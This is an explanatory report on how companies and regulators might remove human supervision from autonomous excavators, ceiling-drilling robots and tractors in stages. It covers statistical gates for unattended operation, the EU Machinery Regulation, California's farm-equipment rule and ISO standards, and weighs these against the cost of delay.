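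European law requires a new safety assessment after some changes to a machine but not others. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines a category of "substantial modification", which includes digital changes. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it therefore requires new protective measures of certain kinds. The manufacturer's own planned updates don't count, although its original risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. Adding a kit that makes a contractor's old excavator autonomous would probably be a substantial modification, unless the excavator's maker had planned for one.

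### Removing one role at a time

A sensible first step is a supervised run, with someone aboard or beside the machine who can stop it. The company logs every takeover and replays it afterwards to estimate what the machine would have done had nobody intervened. A takeover that prevented an injury counts as a failure.

An exclusion zone is the first place where the operator can leave the cab, because the company mainly has to show that the zone works. It has to test the fence, gates and stop button, and check that the zone contains nothing that needs a person's judgement, such as an unmarked pipe. An observer outside the fence can still stop the machine.

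Before a company replaces a dedicated observer with remote helpers shared among several machines, it must show that each machine can keep itself safe until a helper answers, even if the connection fails. It must also show that it has enough helpers for the days when demand is highest, and that someone can get to the machine in person.

Longer unattended periods, with no helper on duty, depend on how often the machine has an urgent problem, one that would become dangerous if nobody dealt with it. If there have been no urgent problems in n hours, the upper limit is 3/n per hour. A company that accepts at most a 1 percent chance of an urgent problem during an unattended period can then calculate its longest permitted length:

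longest unattended period = n/300

If a one percent risk of an urgent problem is acceptable, 3,000 hours of evidence could support letting the machine work alone for a ten-hour night. A full day would take 7,200 hours and a week about 50,000, all with comparable software and ground. No finite record is long enough to support having nobody on call indefinitely. One percent may also be too high a risk, since a machine that worked alone every night could have three or four urgent problems a year.

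The company should decide in advance what will bring supervision back. Some events should do so at once, such as a robot failing to detect a person, leaving the permitted area or failing an inspection of a safety function. For more common events, the company can set a limit on how many may occur in a given period. If a fleet normally needs two physical recoveries in 1,000 hours, the limit could be set so that six or more bring supervision back. Chance alone would produce that many in only about one such period out of 60. If the true rate had tripled, this rule would detect the change in the first 1,000 hours a little more than half the time. A lower limit would detect more changes but cause more false alarms.

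If software may have caused a failure, supervision should return for every machine that runs it. That is possible only if the company still has people who can do the job. Bedrock told Construction Dive that an excavator typically takes about five years to master, so a contractor that lets its operators go may be unable to replace them quickly.

### A mass excavator and a robot in an occupied building

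The gates lead to different results for an excavator moving earth on open ground and a robot drilling ceilings in an occupied office building. The numbers below are examples, and a company would have to justify its own.

| Stage | Excavator on open, fenced ground | Drilling robot in an occupied building |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised run | Operator in the cab for 3,000 hours, in all the soils and weather it will meet | Technician beside the robot for 300 rooms in at least 20 buildings |
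| Nobody aboard or alongside | Gate switches work, surveyors have marked buried pipes, and the machine passes 300 staged tests for each main hazard | Technician checks and locks each room, and opening the door stops the drill |
| Shared remote help | One helper for several machines, with a mechanic within an hour's drive | One helper for several robots, with someone in the building who can arrive within minutes |
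| Longer unattended periods | A ten-hour night after 3,000 hours without an urgent problem | One locked room at a time |
| Supervision returns | After a missed person, or for new soil or new software | After a damaged pipe or cable, a failed door switch, or a move to another building |

An excavator may be ready to work alone sooner than a machine that would do far less harm to anyone it hit. A contractor can keep everyone out of the area while the excavator digs, and thousands of hours of similar digging can all serve as evidence that it digs safely. If it gets stuck overnight, it can usually lower its bucket and wait until morning. The case for letting it work alone is weaker if the work moves towards a road, an occupied trench or an unmarked gas main.

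Office workers, cleaners and visitors have reasons to walk past the robot in the office building, and the contractor cannot train all of them. Each room may have different wiring above the ceiling, so evidence from one building transfers poorly to the next. If each of the 300 rooms takes half an hour, the robot will have worked 150 hours. By the formula, that is enough to justify leaving it unattended for half an hour, or about one room. If the robot drills into a water pipe, the floor below can flood long before morning, and a robot that stops in a corridor may block a fire exit.

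A light robot that only photographs finished work in the same building could meet most of these requirements much earlier, because it carries no drill and can do little harm. Someone would still have to move it if it blocked an escape route.

### What the law and the standards require

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without permanent operator interaction. "Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor and gives them a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement. The machine must be unable to operate when this function is inactive.

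The regulation defines the supervisor as a person but describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so it does not require anyone to watch a screen all day. Under its design principles, manufacturers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". It sets no supervision ratio. Where the supervisory function is required, though, zero-human operation in the strict sense, with nobody responsible for the machine, would be hard to reconcile with the text.

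The supervisor can use the function only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and must have a direct or indirect view of the working area while doing so. A helper who told an excavator to drive around a heap would probably need a separate remote-control system. The machine's own controls must perform the safety functions even when the machine is following the supervisor's order.

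Depending on the risk assessment, the manufacturer has to protect people nearby with an enclosed zone that has guards or protective devices, with equipment that detects people and obstacles, or with both. A safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning has to go through a stricter approval procedure involving an outside body. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers may dispute whether the term covers a detector that stops learning before sale.

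Machines put on the market under the old directive can stay on sale. The regulation mostly excludes farm tractors because they have their own law. Member states may add rules to protect workers who use the machines, as long as those rules do not require changes to the machines that are incompatible with the regulation.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing from a trade-union point of view in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that the EU removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules in May 2026. The European Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani describe a hypothetical forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. Without such records, a company also cannot tell whether its safety case still holds.

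The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*, by contrast, requires self-propelled farm machines to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" while they are moving. The operator of a furrow-guided machine may walk beside it if it travels at no more than two miles an hour and the operator has a good view and stays within ten feet of the controls.

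The state agency Cal/OSHA has issued a memo that allows driverless tractors where no workers are in the danger zone, according to Agri-Pulse. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, thinks the memo also covers robots that treat vines with ultraviolet light at night. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported on 31 August that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her interpretation and that a person in the field still controls the robots.

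California's standards board has rejected two petitions to change the rule. When the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2022) turned down the second, from the tractor company Monarch, its staff noted that federal rules do not specifically address autonomous farm equipment either. The board decided to follow Monarch's experimental trial instead, but the company announced 97 layoffs in November 2025. Board staff have since proposed four options:

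- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines among workers
- require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing
- approve each machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses
- make no new rule for now

By the end of August 2026, the board had not given formal notice of any change.

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), or ISO 17757, is a standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines used in building and mining. It also covers the systems that run the machines and the site infrastructure they depend on. ISO confirmed in 2024 that the standard is still current. The first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), includes requirements for stop systems, perception, access to the autonomous zone and a supervisor system. Its annexes on supervision and change management give only guidance. ISO standards are voluntary unless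 a law or contract makes them binding. Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mines is a separate document.

The 2025 robot standards, ISO 10218 parts 1 and 2, apply to factory robots and the cells they work in. The earlier version required roughly the same reliability from every safety function. Now each function has a default reliability level, such as d for a protective stop and the lower c for an emergency stop, and a designer can choose a different level after a fuller risk assessment. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new test for the maximum force of the weakest class of robots, which have lighter requirements. In September 2026 the EU recognised both parts under the outgoing machinery directive.

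They would be only a partial guide for the ceiling-drilling robot. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), part 1 does not cover robot arms on mobile platforms or places the public can enter. The company would have to use its own risk assessment for the visitors in the corridor.

| Rule | Requires a person | Requires a function | Leaves to risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | A supervisor where the supervisory function applies, without constant watching | Supervision, plus a protected zone, detection of people, or both | Whether supervision is relevant, and which protection to use |
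| California farm rule | Yes, an operator at the controls | Brakes that the operator controls | Nothing by default; companies can apply for a variance |
| ISO 17757 | Gives guidance on supervision | Stop systems, zone access and a supervisor system | How to manage the risks of the particular site |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Only for some tasks, such as work with a hand-held enabling switch | Emergency and protective stops, among others | Reliability levels that differ from the defaults |

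### The cost of waiting

Delaying a safer machine can also lead to deaths. The death rate for farmers and ranchers is almost six times the average for all workers. If 10,000 tractor drivers had that death rate, about two would die each year, and a machine that prevented half of those deaths would save about one life for each year it arrived sooner. Not all deaths among farmers involve tractors, so the benefit could be much smaller.

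Californian farm groups make this argument strongly. In Agri-Pulse, the investor Connie Bowen warns that slow approvals would keep workers exposed to rollovers and pesticides. She adds that start-ups that raise 18 months of funding at a time could not survive a year's wait for a permit. Michael Miiller, who represents the state's winegrape growers, told The Mendocino Voice that unions want data from Californian farms but existing law prevents anyone from collecting it.

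Miiller is right about unsupervised work near people, but companies can get around part of the problem by collecting data with an operator aboard, in empty fields, in other states, or under an experimental variance in California. Variances are slow, however, and only Monarch had used one by the time of the staff report. A variance that let a company pass one gate at a time, and required it to report near misses to the state, would produce the missing evidence without exposing many workers at once.

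Requiring 65 million hours without a death before removing any operator from a cab would amount to a ban. It would also keep operators in danger to gather proof that other evidence can partly replace. At the Jimblebar mine, nearly all the people injured in truck incidents were drivers of staffed trucks, so most of the safety benefit came from taking people out of the cabs.

The argument is much weaker for the later gates. A remote supervisor works in an office, so removing them saves wages but doesn't make them safer. The savings could still help indirectly by making autonomy affordable for small quarries and farms where people would otherwise keep driving. A regulator could reasonably move quickly to allow machines without drivers in the cab inside an exclusion zone, but require far more evidence before allowing them to work without any human helper.
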